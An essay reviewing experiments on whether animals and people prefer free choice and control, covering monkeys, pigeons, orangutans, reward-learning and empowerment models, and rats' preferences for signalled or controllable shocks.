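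Even then, the yoked order may not exactly match what the monkey would have chosen, because it repeats what the monkey chose last time and the monkey may now want something slightly different. Perdue and colleagues answer that each monkey's favourite order was highly consistent, which makes this problem small but doesn't remove it. A free choice is more useful than a copied one whenever tastes change, and an animal could prefer it for that reason alone.

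A widely used summary of this experiment overstates the result. In *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, Englund and Cronin write that the monkeys "maintained this preference for choice" when the computer copied their order. The abstract of the original paper uses a similar phrase but limits the finding to "some of the monkeys" and adds that they preferred choice "to a lesser extent". Without those qualifications, a reader would expect most of the eleven monkeys to have preferred free choice to the yoked order. Only one did with the first icons, and four of ten did with the last.

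The experiment can't show that choice is a primary reinforcer rather than a conditioned one, although Englund and Cronin also count it among the studies that do. The monkeys were between 4 and 19 years old and had already earned food by choosing tasks from menus in earlier studies, so the menus could easily have acquired value from the food that followed them.

### Better work on chosen tasks

Two earlier experiments with the same kind of menu measured how well monkeys performed the tasks. Washburn, Hopkins and Rumbaugh (1991) let rhesus monkeys choose which tasks to do, and the monkeys scored significantly higher on tasks they had chosen than on the same tasks when the computer assigned them. Beran and colleagues (2007) let capuchins choose only the order of the tasks, as in the later experiments, and the capuchins did better than when the order was random or yoked.

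Englund and Cronin say the capuchins' task performance improved, while Perdue, Beran and colleagues say more cautiously that it improved on "some aspects of some tasks".

A monkey may do better on a chosen task because having chosen it is motivating. But it may also pick the memory task when it is alert and the chasing task when it is restless, and so score better because each task suits its state at the time. Comparing scores on the same task, as Washburn and colleagues did, does not rule this out, since the monkey did the chosen and assigned tasks at different times. Assigning tasks in the same order as they were chosen (a yoked order) helps only partly, because it does not reproduce the monkey's mood at each choice.

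Better scores also don't show that the monkeys liked choosing. Capuchins improved in Beran's experiment, but no capuchin went out of its way to choose with the last yoked icons in the later experiment.

### Keeping an option, and using it

Perdue and Brown tested whether capuchins would work to keep an option. As Englund and Cronin describe it, the monkeys could pick either of two icons that differed in risk but gave the same reward overall. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and if the monkey neglected it for long enough, it disappeared. Picking the shrunken icon restored it to full size. The capuchins periodically picked the icon they liked less, which kept it from disappearing.

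This fits a liking for having options, as does the pigeons' preference for the side with a yellow key they almost never pecked. But animals also sometimes sample their alternatives when none is about to disappear, and a shrinking picture may attract attention because it is changing. The important comparison is therefore with an icon that stays the same size. If the capuchins returned to the less-liked icon mainly when it had become very small, they were probably trying to keep it, but if they returned at about the same rate regardless of its size, they were just sampling. Keeping the icon also lost them little reward, because both icons were equally rewarding in the long run.

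An animal can have practical reasons to keep options open. Hutchinson (2005), in *Is more choice always desirable?*, observes that an animal that heads for two targets instead of one still has somewhere to go if one vanishes. Heading for a group of targets also delays the final decision, which helps if circumstances change. Natural selection could therefore favour a liking for options without the animal wanting control. The argument applies both to a rat with two routes to its food and to a capuchin with two icons.

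Hutchinson also notes that the laboratory experiments showing "mild preferences" for free choice let animals choose how to get food, such as which key to peck, but not which food to get. At the time, he knew of no study that tested whether animals go to places where they know the food is more varied. *Do monkeys choose to choose?* also offered only a choice of how to get food, since every task earned the same pellets.

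In *How to spend a token?* (2010), capuchins overall preferred a choice of different foods to their favourite food alone. Each monkey chose between two tokens that it could exchange with the experimenter. One token let it pick from its favourite food and nine others that it liked less. The other bought only the favourite, either as a single piece or as a pick from ten identical pieces.

The capuchins then often picked one of the less-liked foods. A monkey that valued only the act of choosing could have taken its favourite every time. The experimenters interpret the result as variety-seeking, which helps an omnivore find new foods and eat a balanced diet. So when the options are different foods, we can learn very little from a preference for free choice about whether animals want control. The monkeys that chose the order of their tasks are better evidence, because they usually chose the same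 order rather than varying it.

### Orangutans at a touchscreen

In *Do Great Apes Choose to Choose?* (2020), Ritvo gave three orangutans a touchscreen version of the concurrent-chains procedure. Like Voss and Homzie's rats, they picked between two routes, only one of which offered a further choice. Both routes earned the same food. All three orangutans at first preferred the route with the choice, but their preferences varied in two control conditions. Ritvo concluded that orangutans have a weaker tendency to choose than the species other researchers had tested.

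A simpler possibility was that the orangutans did not understand the display. They had found it hard to learn which icons went with which foods. Ritvo tested whether five orangutans ranked pictures of foods in the same order as the foods themselves. They did so only with certain picture formats, and did better with prints than with images on a screen. A weak preference in the first experiment might have arisen partly because the pictures meant little to the animals.

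Ritvo then repeated the test of choice with a type of digital picture that the orangutans could recognise. In one experiment the options looked different but led to the same outcome, and in the other both the options and the outcomes differed. The orangutans preferred free choice, but competing factors could outweigh this preference. It also depended on what advantage the choice gave them and varied between individuals.

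An animal with a strong drive for control should want the choice even when it gains nothing else by it, so the preference's dependence on advantage counts against such a drive. Ritvo suggests thinking of the preference as a matter of degree instead of something a species has or lacks. The monkeys' results also suggest this, and the degree can change sharply within one animal. The rhesus monkey Han picked free choice 99% of the time when the alternative was a random order, but 46% of the time with the next pair of icons, when the alternative was a copy of Han's own order.

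## Can ordinary reward learning explain the preference for choice?

After their experiment with green and red keys, Catania and Sagvolden suggested that an animal could come to prefer free choice because free choice has usually brought it better things. Several options are more likely than one to include what an animal most wants at a given moment, and animals may learn this over their lives. Catania and Sagvolden also suggested that the preference may have evolved because having options helped animals survive. A pigeon could then inherit the preference without ever having benefited from it.

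### The better of two options

A simple model shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose that a pigeon's liking for each of two keys changes from moment to moment, perhaps because it is sometimes standing nearer to one and sometimes to the other. Each key's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two values vary independently. A forced choice is then worth 0.50 on average. In a free choice the bird can take whichever key is better. The chance that both values are below some number x is x², so the better key is worth on average:

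∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

If the bird divided its pecks in proportion to these values, it would give the free choice 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.50), or 57% of them. Real pigeons show a weaker preference, of around 52.5%. Values that varied only between about 0.34 and 0.66 would produce a preference of that size, so brief changes in what the bird prefers could explain it even when the food is identical.

In the model, the best of n keys has an average value of n ÷ (n + 1), which is 0.75 for three keys and 0.80 for four. In *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, Catania and his colleagues also count the lack of any reliable increase in preference with extra keys against the learned explanation. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a third key adds only half as much value as the second did, and half of a preference that is already hard to measure could easily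 go unnoticed.

Ordinary reward learning has more trouble explaining the yellow key, which the birds almost never pecked. If green is always better, adding yellow doesn't improve the best available option. Reward learning can explain the preference only if the birds had come to like having options in other situations, where options had led to rewards, and carried that liking over. Free choice would then be a conditioned reinforcer. But *On the origin of the reward function* describes conditioning as attaching value to the stimulus that came before the reward, such as a light or a tone. For free choice in general to gain value this way, the bird would have to treat two working keys in a laboratory as similar to two patches of grain in a field.

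The evolved explanation accounts for the yellow key more easily. Suppose that any food source fails on one day in five. An animal with one source eats on 80% of days, and an animal with two independent sources eats on 96%. If pigeons evolved a preference for spare options because of this advantage, they would also have it in a laboratory, where the first key never fails and the spare is useless. However, this kind of evolutionary explanation can be fitted to almost any preference. It is testable only if it predicts something that learning does not, such as a preference in young birds that have always been fed one piece of food at a time.

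### Giving people a reason to like choice

No experiment has controlled pigeons' choices throughout their lives, but researchers have changed people's preference for choice by rewarding it. Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez (2011), in *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice*, had seven undergraduates play a computer game of chance. In the free choice, the students picked three numbers out of eight. In the restricted choice, the computer picked the numbers and the students only decided their order. At first the students either had no consistent preference or preferred the restricted choice. When the experimenters rewarded them for selecting the free choice, their preference for it rose at once. It stayed higher in later sessions when both options were rewarded equally, and in five of the seven students the change was strong and lasting.

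*Shifting preferences for choice‐making opportunities through histories of differential reinforcer quality* did something similar with five preschool children. Sometimes choosing led to larger rewards that the children liked better, and sometimes not choosing did. When the experimenters made the rewards equal again, the children's preferences had shifted toward whichever option had led to the better rewards.

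So animals and people can quickly learn to prefer choice. This does not show where the preference originally came from, because experience can also change inborn tastes. None of the students began with a consistent preference for free choice, despite whatever they had inherited and some twenty years of choosing their own meals and clothes. This is a puzzle for both of Catania and Sagvolden's explanations. Perhaps the students saw no reason to prefer choosing because picking numbers in a game of chance is obviously pointless.

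Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022) argue in *Choosing to choose or not* that past rewards cannot fully explain the preference for choice. In their first experiment, 107 people opened boxes on a screen to earn points, choosing for themselves in one block of 50 trials and following the computer's picks in another. The sequence of points was identical in both blocks. When asked how they wanted to play a final block, 81% preferred to choose for themselves. They had enjoyed choosing more, rating it 6.5 out of 9 against 5.0, but guessed that they had earned about the same number of points in each block. Only the difference in enjoyment predicted who would want to choose again.

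In later experiments, the preference was weaker when people had another mental task to do at the same time, and when they only imagined the game. Shoval and colleagues reason that a preference learned over a lifetime should not change much with an extra task or a few dozen more choices. They conclude that the act of choosing must itself be rewarding. The finding about enjoyment supports this conclusion, but the extra task is weaker evidence because it makes choosing harder, and people might avoid the effort no matter how much they had learned to value choice.

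### Learning more from one's own successes

Animals might also overrate what they choose because they learn about it differently. In a standard model of reward learning, an animal keeps an estimate of what each option is worth and corrects it after every outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. Suppose that an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that after its own choices the animal has a learning rate of 0.2 for good outcomes and 0.1 for bad ones. Its estimate V will settle where the average rise equals the average fall:

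0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.1 × V, so V = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

If the learning rates are equal after forced choices, the same option settles at its true value of 0.50. The animal would then prefer the option it had chosen for itself, although both gave a reward equally often. The size of this illusion depends on how often the option gives one.

| How often the option pays | Learned value after forced choices | Learned value after own choices | Difference |
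|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

There is good evidence for something like this in people. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, tested whether people overvalue options they have chosen freely. Eighty people learned how often different Japanese characters won or lost them a point (Brown University, 2014). They chose freely among one set of characters and had to accept the choices made for them in another. The experimenters repeated each free choice exactly in the forced set (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015, *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*). When people later had to pick between a character they had chosen and its equally good counterpart from the forced set, they tended to pick the one they had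 chosen.

They did this only for characters that won more often than they lost. The simple model above wrongly inflates the value of a 20% option more than that of an 80% one. Cockburn and colleagues used a more elaborate model based on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. In their account, these structures detect that they have just selected an action and amplify the dopamine signal that follows an unexpected reward. This helps the brain to credit the right action, and overvaluing one's own choices is a side effect. If so, people don't learn to prefer chosen options from the benefits of choosing, nor did the preference evolve because options are useful.

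Niv and colleagues point out that other mechanisms also fit the data. People may pay more attention when they have to earn a reward by choosing well. But if attention sped up learning from good and bad outcomes equally, it would not produce a bias in the simple model, because with both rates at 0.2 the estimate again settles at 0.50. This case is relevant because *My choice, my actions* (2024), a study of the brain's electrical activity, found that free choice strengthens the response to bad feedback as well as good. That result would be unexpected if free choice amplified only successes, though a stronger response to bad feedback need not mean more learning from it.

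Niv and colleagues also consider whether people chose a character at moments when they happened to like it more. This is the same idea as the momentary values of the two keys, and a yoked copy would not reproduce those moments. Niv and colleagues reject this explanation because it predicts a stronger bias for the poorer characters, and Cockburn and colleagues found no bias for them.

Biased learning explains the pigeon results poorly. In Catania's 1975 experiment and in Goldsmith's with hens, every terminal link ended with food, so the last row of the table applies. A well-trained bird should have had no preference, but most of the birds had one. In *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference*, food came half the time, the rate at which the model predicts the largest difference, but few of the pigeons preferred free choice, and a position bias may explain most of those preferences.

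Ordinary learning can also lead an animal to overrate free choice because of chance variation in small samples. Suppose an animal values a free choice by whichever of its two options has given a reward more often so far, when both give one half the time. After one try of each, the option with the better record has given a reward 0.75 of the time on average, because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of them gave a reward. After four tries of each the figure is 0.64, and after 25 it is 0.56. Munuera and colleagues discuss this bias in connection with Q-learning, a common learning method in which the value of a situation is based on the best action available in it. The resulting preference should fade with practice, and it should never arise if the options always give a reward.

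### Empowerment

A creature could also value influence directly, whether or not influence had ever brought it a reward. Empowerment is the most precise version of this idea. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces it to Klyubin and colleagues, who in 2005 defined it as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions, A, and what it observes afterwards, O:

empowerment = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

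H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the agent will observe, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what it did. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the result. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. It is zero if the actions change nothing, and log₂ N bits if they can reliably produce any of N distinguishable results (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

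Taking the maximum makes a large difference. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picked at random, it would nearly always end up in the first state, so its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits of information. If it chose the last action half the time, they would carry one bit, which is its empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure concerns only the agent's potential influence, not what it actually does.

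If a pigeon can peck either of two keys, and both bring the same food after the same wait, the choice of key gives it no empowerment, because H(O) and H(O | A) are both zero. If each key instead delivers food at random half the time, H(O) and H(O | A) are both one bit, so the difference is still zero. A bird that wanted only empowerment would have no reason to prefer two such keys to one.

This holds only if the results are indistinguishable. A pigeon can presumably see which key it has pecked, and if that counts as an observation, two keys give it one bit. The formula doesn't specify what counts, so a researcher can get either prediction. Catania and Sagvolden's four-key experiment avoids this problem. Whether the bird has three green keys and one red or one green and three red, it can produce food or no food, which is one bit. If we also count the sight of the pecked key, each arrangement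 has four distinguishable results, or two bits. The two arrangements give equal empowerment under either count, yet the pigeons preferred the one with three green keys.

Empowerment includes unused possibilities, but it doesn't seem to explain the yellow key well. A bird could already delay its food to 40 seconds by waiting before it pecked green, so yellow gave it little new influence over when it ate. In *Escape from freedom*, the red key did add a new result, a tiny immediate meal, and the pigeons avoided it.

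### Where the predictions differ

The models are easiest to tell apart when payoffs are equal, when the alternative is a copy of the animal's own earlier choice, and when the animal meets new stimuli.

| Model | Equal payoffs | Yoked order | New stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary values | Prefers free choice if its tastes fluctuate | Prefers free choice only as far as its tastes have changed since the copied choice | No preference until it has sampled them, unless it generalises from earlier choices |
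| Biased learning | Prefers free choice if rewards are uncertain | The same, because copying the rewards does not copy the bias | No preference at first, then a growing one as rewards arrive |
| Empowerment | No preference if the results are indistinguishable | Prefers free choice as strongly as over a random order | Prefers free choice once it knows that its actions have different effects |

An inherited liking for options would differ from all of these in the last column, because it could appear as soon as the animal saw that it had two usable options.

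The monkeys that chose the order of their tasks fit the model of momentary values best. With two keys whose values are redrawn at random each time, a copy of an old choice is worth 0.50, no better than a forced choice. If tastes never change, the copy is worth 0.67, as much as a free choice. The monkeys' favourite orders were very stable, so a copied order should have satisfied them almost completely, and on average it did. Empowerment instead predicts that the monkeys would avoid copied and random orders about equally, because choosing the order of four tasks gives them 24 options, or 4.6 bits, while any order set by the computer gives them no influence over the sequence. Biased learning is hard to judge here because the monkeys nearly always succeeded at the tasks, which left few surprises to amplify.

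### A stricter test with people

Munuera and colleagues designed their experiments to separate learning about rewards from the preference for choice. In each block, people first practised the free and forced options equally often, without choosing which they got. They learned which abstract pictures tended to produce a reward, shown as a large euro sign. After this practice, they could choose between free and forced trials. In the first experiment, with 58 people, the best picture in the free choice was rewarded exactly as often as the picture in the forced choice.

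People picked the free choice on 64% of trials. They did so from the start of the test, before they had been rewarded for deciding between free and forced trials, and the preference was about the same whether the best picture gave a reward 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The 100% condition is the most informative because one free picture always gave a reward and the other never did, so choosing could only lose people rewards. They won slightly less often when they chose, on 98.9% of free trials compared with every forced one. People had nothing left to learn about the pictures, and most kept to the winning one, so they weren't sampling for variety.

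When rewards are guaranteed, lucky samples cannot explain a preference for choice, and biased learning can explain only a temporary one. With the learning rates used above and a starting value of zero, 24 rewards in a row raise the learned value to 0.995 after free choices and 0.92 after forced ones. The gap should close with more rewards, but the preference stayed level throughout the test. Munuera and colleagues got a better fit by adding a fixed bonus to every reward a person chose. They caution that a bonus and unequal learning rates are hard to tell apart in most data. A bonus also describes the preference more than it explains it, since it leaves open why people value a reward more when they have chosen it.

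The second experiment measured how much reward people would give up to choose freely. The best free picture gave a reward 75% of the time throughout, while the forced picture did so 75% of the time at first, then 85% or 95%. The share of free choices was 68% when the rates were equal, but fell to 49% when the forced picture's rate was 85% and 39% when it was 95%. The researchers estimated that people would be indifferent when the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time, about 17% more often than the free one.

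Some people resembled the pigeons that avoided a choice with one bad option in it. For 16 of the 58 people in the first experiment, the best-fitting model gave some weight to the worst available outcome, even if the person never picked it. If someone gives the worst picture a weight of 0.2, a free choice between a picture that always pays and one that never does is worth 0.8, compared with 1 for the forced choice. Without a large enough bonus for choosing, that person will avoid the free choice. Sakagami and Makise's idea that pigeons average everything on offer is the same model with a weight of 0.5. The model also needed the bonus to fit most of the 16, so the same person can like having a choice and dread choosing badly.

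In the third experiment, Munuera and colleagues reduced controllability by having the computer sometimes swap the picture a person had selected for the other one, on both free and forced trials. All pictures paid 75% of the time, so the swaps didn't affect how much anyone won. Without swaps, a person's key press determines which of two pictures appears, giving the person one bit of empowerment. Empowerment falls to 0.39 bits with swaps on 15% of trials and to 0.12 bits with swaps on 30%. The preference for free choice fell much less, from 69% to about 64%, and the drop was not statistically significant.

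If the preference for free choice had been proportional to people's influence over the pictures, most of it should have disappeared. It did not, but the more often the computer swapped pictures, the less likely people were to return to free choice after a forced trial. After free trials without a swap, they tended to stay with a picture that had been rewarded and to leave one that hadn't. After a swap, they tended to repeat their choice regardless of the result. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. It could also be sensible caution, since people learn little about the picture they selected from a reward that came from a different one.

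We can't assume that the same is true of animals. The researchers told people that the odds would not change between practice and test, while a pigeon can learn this only by pecking. The rewards also differed. People received a fixed payment and were told that 10 of their 40 euros depended on doing every trial correctly, so a lost euro sign cost them little or nothing, whereas the pigeons were hungry and working for food. The percentages also measure different things. Each person in Shoval's experiment answered only once, and a slight preference in most of them would be enough for 81% to ask to choose. In the monkeys' first test against a random order, for example, 82% of them preferred free choice, but only slightly.

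People may also answer as they think they should. In Shoval's first experiment, people chose for themselves in one block and followed the computer in the other. After the first block, those who had chosen felt hardly more in control than those who had followed the computer. A clear difference appeared only after the second block, when people could compare the two arrangements. Shoval and colleagues suspect that some had guessed by then what the experiment was about.

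## Do animals prefer unpleasant events that they control?

A second working key gives a pigeon more options, but no more control over whether food arrives. In the 1960s the biologist J. L. Kavanau studied a more obvious kind of control in captive rodents, which could press levers to start and stop the motors that drove their running wheels. Kavanau and Brant (1965), in *Wheel-running Preferences of Peromyscus*, write that rodents find it rewarding to run in such wheels. Citing Kavanau (1963), *Compulsory regime and control of environment in animal behaviour I. Wheel-running*, they also suggest that controlling a wheel may reward rodents "quite independently of exercise".

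It is hard to test for a desire for control with running wheels, because mice like running so much. Kavanau (1967) reports in *Behavior of captive white-footed mice* that wild mice ran up to 31 km in 24 hours. A mouse that presses a lever to start the motor may simply want to run. The motor also takes away some control, because it sets the speed, while a mouse in an ordinary wheel sets its own.

A fairer test would let a mouse choose between a wheel that it controls and a yoked wheel that replays the mouse's earlier starts and stops. Starting the wheel and seeing whether the mouse stops it would not be enough, because the mouse might have been eating or asleep, and might object to the timing without minding who pressed the switch. A mouse that turns off a light switched on by an experimenter might also object only to the timing.

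Electric shock avoids this problem, since a rat presumably never wants a shock. Experimenters can therefore let the rat choose between the same shocks with and without control.

### Why control brings predictability with it

An animal that controls a shock can usually predict it too, like the rat whose lever stopped a noise. Scheuer and Greenberg (1982), in *Preference for predictable vs. controllable shock*, explain this with conditional probabilities, following Seligman, Maier and Solomon:

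controllable: p(shock | response) ≠ p(shock | no response)

predictable: p(shock | signal) ≠ p(shock | no signal)

The two lines have the same form, and the rat's own press can serve as the signal. Suppose that a rat presses on half of all trials, and that a shock follows 10% of the trials with a press and 90% of the trials without one. Before we know what the rat did, a shock is as likely as not, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once we know, 0.47 bits remain. The difference, 0.53 bits, measures how much the rat's action affects the shock, and it also measures how well the action predicts the shock. (It is the same quantity, I(A; O), that empowerment maximises.)

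An animal can predict an event without controlling it. A rat may hear a tone that signals exactly when a shock is coming, yet be unable to do anything about it. Experimenters can therefore study predictability without control, but they can only reduce the predictability that comes with control, not remove it completely. They can do this, for example, by making a lever press bring a shock only occasionally and at irregular times.

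### Rats that chose to be warned

Rats strongly prefer predictable shocks to unpredictable ones. The psychologist Pietro Badia and his colleagues found that rats chose shocks with a warning signal over shocks without one, whether or not the rats could escape them. In further experiments, rats accepted more shocks, longer shocks or stronger shocks to get the signal.

When a rat can avoid a shock, it has a practical reason to want a warning. Keehn (1959) gave rats a shock every 20 seconds, but each response postponed the next shock by 20 seconds. Half the rats heard a tone four seconds before each shock was due. They responded less often than the others but still received fewer shocks, and eventually they responded only during the tone. A warning can't help in this way when a rat can't escape or avoid the shock, so a preference for signalled inescapable shock needs another explanation.

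*Revisão Sistemática sobre Preferência por Choques Sinalizados* (Terhoch, 2021), an undergraduate thesis that reviews 24 papers, concludes that researchers have widely replicated the preference for signaled shocks in rats and people, with few negative results. They have not agreed on its cause.

Some critics argued that the apparent preference for signalled shocks came from the way the experiments measured choice. In the usual changeover procedure, a rat receives shocks without warnings until it presses a lever, which brings a few minutes of shocks with warnings. The rat can press to enter the signalled condition but not to leave it. If being shocked makes a rat repeat its last action, which psychologists call response fixation, it might keep pressing even if it had no preference for the signals. Abbott (1984), in *Preference for signaled over unsignaled shock schedules*, used a symmetrical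 procedure and ruled out both the asymmetry and response fixation as explanations.

### Knowing when it is safe

There are two main explanations for why a rat would want a warning about a shock it can't escape. According to the preparatory-response hypothesis, the warning lets the rat brace itself in some way that makes the shock hurt less. According to the safety-signal hypothesis, the rat benefits from the silence between warnings. If a five-second tone precedes every shock and shocks come every four minutes on average, the rat has reason to be afraid only about 2% of the time, rather than all the time as it would without the tone.

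Terhoch recounts that Seligman (1968) found a large difference between the effects of predictable and unpredictable shocks on rats' behavior. The rats had learned to press a lever for food. One group then received shocks that always followed a one-minute signal, and a second group received the same number of shocks and signals at unrelated times. By the end of this phase, the first group was pressing at about 65% of its original rate and the second at about 5%. The rats with a reliable warning could evidently keep feeding when the signal was off.

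This doesn't show why rats choose warnings, because an ordinary warning gives them both a chance to prepare and a period of safety. Arabian and Desiderato (1975), in *Preference for signaled shock*, separated the two by using a light as well as a tone. They confined each of 24 rats to one side of a two-compartment box and then the other, for 20 minutes each. On each side the rat received five half-second shocks, five tones and ten minutes of light. The sides differed only in the timing of these events relative to one another.

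On a side with safe periods, shocks came only while the light was on, so darkness meant safety. On a side with warnings, a five-second tone preceded each shock. On a side without warnings, the tones came at times unrelated to the shocks. After each round of training, the experimenters removed the partition and let the rat move freely for ten minutes without shocks or tones. They did this twice a day for ten days, with eight rats in each group.

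| Group | Side that the rats preferred | Other side | Time on the preferred side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe periods and warnings | neither | 72% |
| B | safe periods only | neither | 82% |
| C | safe periods only | safe periods and warnings | 82% |

The results from groups A and B suggest that rats want safe periods and will choose them with or without a warning. Group C's results suggest that rats dislike the warning itself. When both sides had safe periods, all eight rats came to prefer the side where the tone gave no information about the shock. In the usual procedure, rats may accept the warning because they can't have the safe periods without it.

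This result is hard to reconcile with a general desire for predictability. Group C avoided the more predictable side, where a rat could know both when it was safe and exactly when each shock was coming. Arabian and Desiderato propose that the tone became frightening because shocks followed it. They also saw these rats squeal and jump more when shocked on the side with the warnings. Alternatively, they suggest, the rats may have tried to do something about the shock when they heard the tone, and the shock then punished the attempt.

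Arabian and Desiderato suggest that warnings cause short bursts of fear and that a lack of safe periods causes lasting fear. The rats' weight changes and defecation fit this distinction. Group C, which had safe periods on both sides, gained 29 g on average, while the other groups lost about 20 g. Group B, the only group that never had a reliable warning, defecated least, which is a common sign of less fear in rats.

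One result fits the safety-signal hypothesis less well. The light was off in the first preference test of each day and on in the second, but the rats' preferences didn't differ significantly between the two. If the hypothesis were right, Groups A and B should have changed sides when the light was on, because all five shocks on their preferred side had come during ten minutes of light, or one every two minutes. On the other side, shocks had come once every four minutes throughout. The rats seem to have learned to like a place that was safe half the time, and they didn't leave it when the danger signal came on. Since no shocks came during the tests, they may also have learned that the light was harmless once the partition was out.

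Badia and Culbertson's 1972 experiment provides separate evidence for safety signals. Pressing a lever turned on a light for three minutes, during which a tone preceded every shock. The light without the tone therefore meant that no shock was about to come. After the rats had learned to press, the experimenters made a press produce only part of this arrangement. The rats kept pressing longest when a press produced only the light, and soon stopped when it produced only the tones.

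### Could the rats make the shock weaker?

If the preparatory-response hypothesis is right, a preference for predictable shocks would really be a preference for control. If a rat that hears a tone can shift its feet so that less current passes through it, the "uncontrollable" shock is partly controllable, and the tone is useful because the rat can use it to time the movement. Control would still be a means to less pain.

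After measuring the current in an experiment on signalled shock, Furedy and Biederman proposed that rats do this. But their box was fairly large, and the shocks lasted five seconds and were not scrambled. A scrambler keeps changing which bars of the metal floor carry the current, so that a rat can't find two safe bars to stand on. Without one, a rat has a good chance of finding two safe bars in five seconds.

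Imada, Mino and colleagues (1981), in *Measurement of current flow through the rat under signaled and unsignaled grid-shock*, repeated the measurement with one-second scrambled shocks in a box too narrow for a rat to sit parallel to the bars. Fifteen rats had a five-second warning before each shock, and fourteen had tones unrelated to the shocks. After 60 shocks, the experimenters measured the current during the next 30. The rats with warnings did not reduce the current. If anything, they let slightly more through, but the difference was borderline significant only in the last five trials. The two groups had about the same number of feet on the floor when the shock began.

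Rats can learn to lessen a shock, but it may take a very long time. Imada and colleagues describe another experiment in their laboratory in which four rats received 720 shocks a day for 55 days. On the sixteenth day, after more than 10,000 shocks, one rat suddenly began to jump in a way that cut its contact with each shock from 300 milliseconds to about 180. The other three also began to rear and jump before the shock, with no obvious benefit. By contrast, all of Arabian and Desiderato's rats had consistent preferences by the sixth day, after no more than about 120 shocks. Rats also prefer a signal before the shock to one after it when the shock is to the tail, where a change of posture can't weaken it.

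Imada and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of current is not a perfect measure of pain, because pain also depends on where the current enters the body and how concentrated it is. A rat could also prepare itself in ways that don't show in its posture. But changes in posture are unlikely to explain why rats in general prefer a warning.

### Direct tests of control

In Schuster and Rachlin (1968), *Indifference between punishment and free shock*, pigeons pecked for food on two keys, one at a time, with identical food schedules. On one key every peck brought a shock, so a bird could reduce the shocks by pecking less. On the other, shocks came regardless of what the bird did.

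The pigeons noticed the difference, because they pecked less on the first key but not on the second. But when Schuster and Rachlin let them choose between the conditions, the birds chose whichever had the lower rate of shock, whether or not their own pecks caused the shocks. This suggests that they valued control only because it spared them shocks. However, a bird could use its control only by pecking less on a key that brought food, and it may have disliked that conflict. This dislike could have cancelled out a small preference for control.

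Bruce Abbott's experiments gave rats a more useful kind of control. Scheuer and Greenberg cite a 1979 paper by Abbott and Badia as finding no consistent preference for control. Abbott later described what is presumably the same work in a mailing-list debate with the control theorist Bill Powers, archived as Powers (1995), *Shocking experiments with rats*. In one condition, each shock lasted until the rat pressed an escape lever, or 15 seconds if it never did. The rats learned to stay poised over the lever and ended the shocks after 100 to 300 milliseconds on average. In the other, the rat could not reach the lever, and every shock lasted a fixed time that matched what the rat achieved by pressing.

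A separate changeover lever let the rats switch from escapable to inescapable shock in some sessions, and from inescapable to escapable shock in others. The rats stayed in whichever condition they started in. If the apparatus moved them to the other one, they did not try to go back.

Powers objected that the rats had hardly any control, because every shock still lasted at least a tenth of a second, and that they might not have been able to tell such weak control from none. Abbott replied that a rat that ended a shock after 0.15 seconds had cut it to 1% of its full 15 seconds, and that the rats could easily tell the conditions apart because the lever was present in only one.

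Powers also said he would have preferred an experiment in which rats could prevent shocks altogether, followed by a replay of the same shocks with the lever disconnected. Abbott had already run such an experiment. In one session, the rats could postpone shocks by pressing the lever, and they received a shock only when they made a mistake. In the next, the apparatus replayed the same pattern of shocks whatever the rats did. The rats again did not try to stay with the shocks they could avoid or to get away from them.

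The replay is the better test in one way, because both control and predictability favoured the condition in which pressing worked. A press in that condition guaranteed some time without a shock, which a press during the replay did not. If rats cared much about either control or predictability, they should have preferred that condition to the replay. They didn't, which is also some evidence against the safety-signal hypothesis, although shocks were rare in both conditions and the rats may have had little to gain by switching.

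Rats can also seem indifferent because two preferences cancel out. A rat with an escape lever has to stand ready and press it after every shock, while a rat without one can do as it likes. Rick Marken, who also took part in the debate, expected rats with good enough control to always choose the matching condition without control, because they would get the same result with no work. Abbott's rats didn't do that either. Perhaps they valued control just enough to make up for the work, or perhaps neither mattered enough for them to press the changeover lever. Leaving a disconnected escape lever within reach in the condition without control would have made the effort more equal, if the rats had kept pressing it.

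### Predictability against control

Scheuer and Greenberg made four rats choose between control and predictability. The thirsty rats pressed a lever for water. In the predictable condition, a background noise stopped for 30 seconds before each shock, which the rat could not prevent. In the controllable condition, there was no warning, and the first press after an irregular interval, averaging three minutes, brought a shock along with any water it earned. A rat could avoid all the shocks by not pressing, but then it would get no water.

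The rats strongly preferred the predictable condition. Pressing a second lever switched conditions for two minutes, and the rat had to press again to stay longer. When this lever led to the predictable condition, the rats spent between 49% and 83% of their time there, which takes roughly 44 to 75 presses in a three-hour session. When it led to the controllable condition, they spent 3% to 18% of their time there in the first round and 16% to 40% in the second. They pressed for water at least as fast in the controllable condition as in the predictable one, so they received about the same number of shocks in both.

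Scheuer and Greenberg point out that the comparison was uneven, so this result doesn't show that rats care more about predictability than control. A shock always followed the warning and never came without it, but the rats' control over shocks was poor. A rat that pressed 20 times a minute would get a shock for about one press in 60, with no way to tell which. The controllable condition also forced the rat to choose between drinking and safety. In the predictable condition it could drink without risk for about five-sixths of the time, which a rat might well prefer even if it had no interest in predictability for its own sake.

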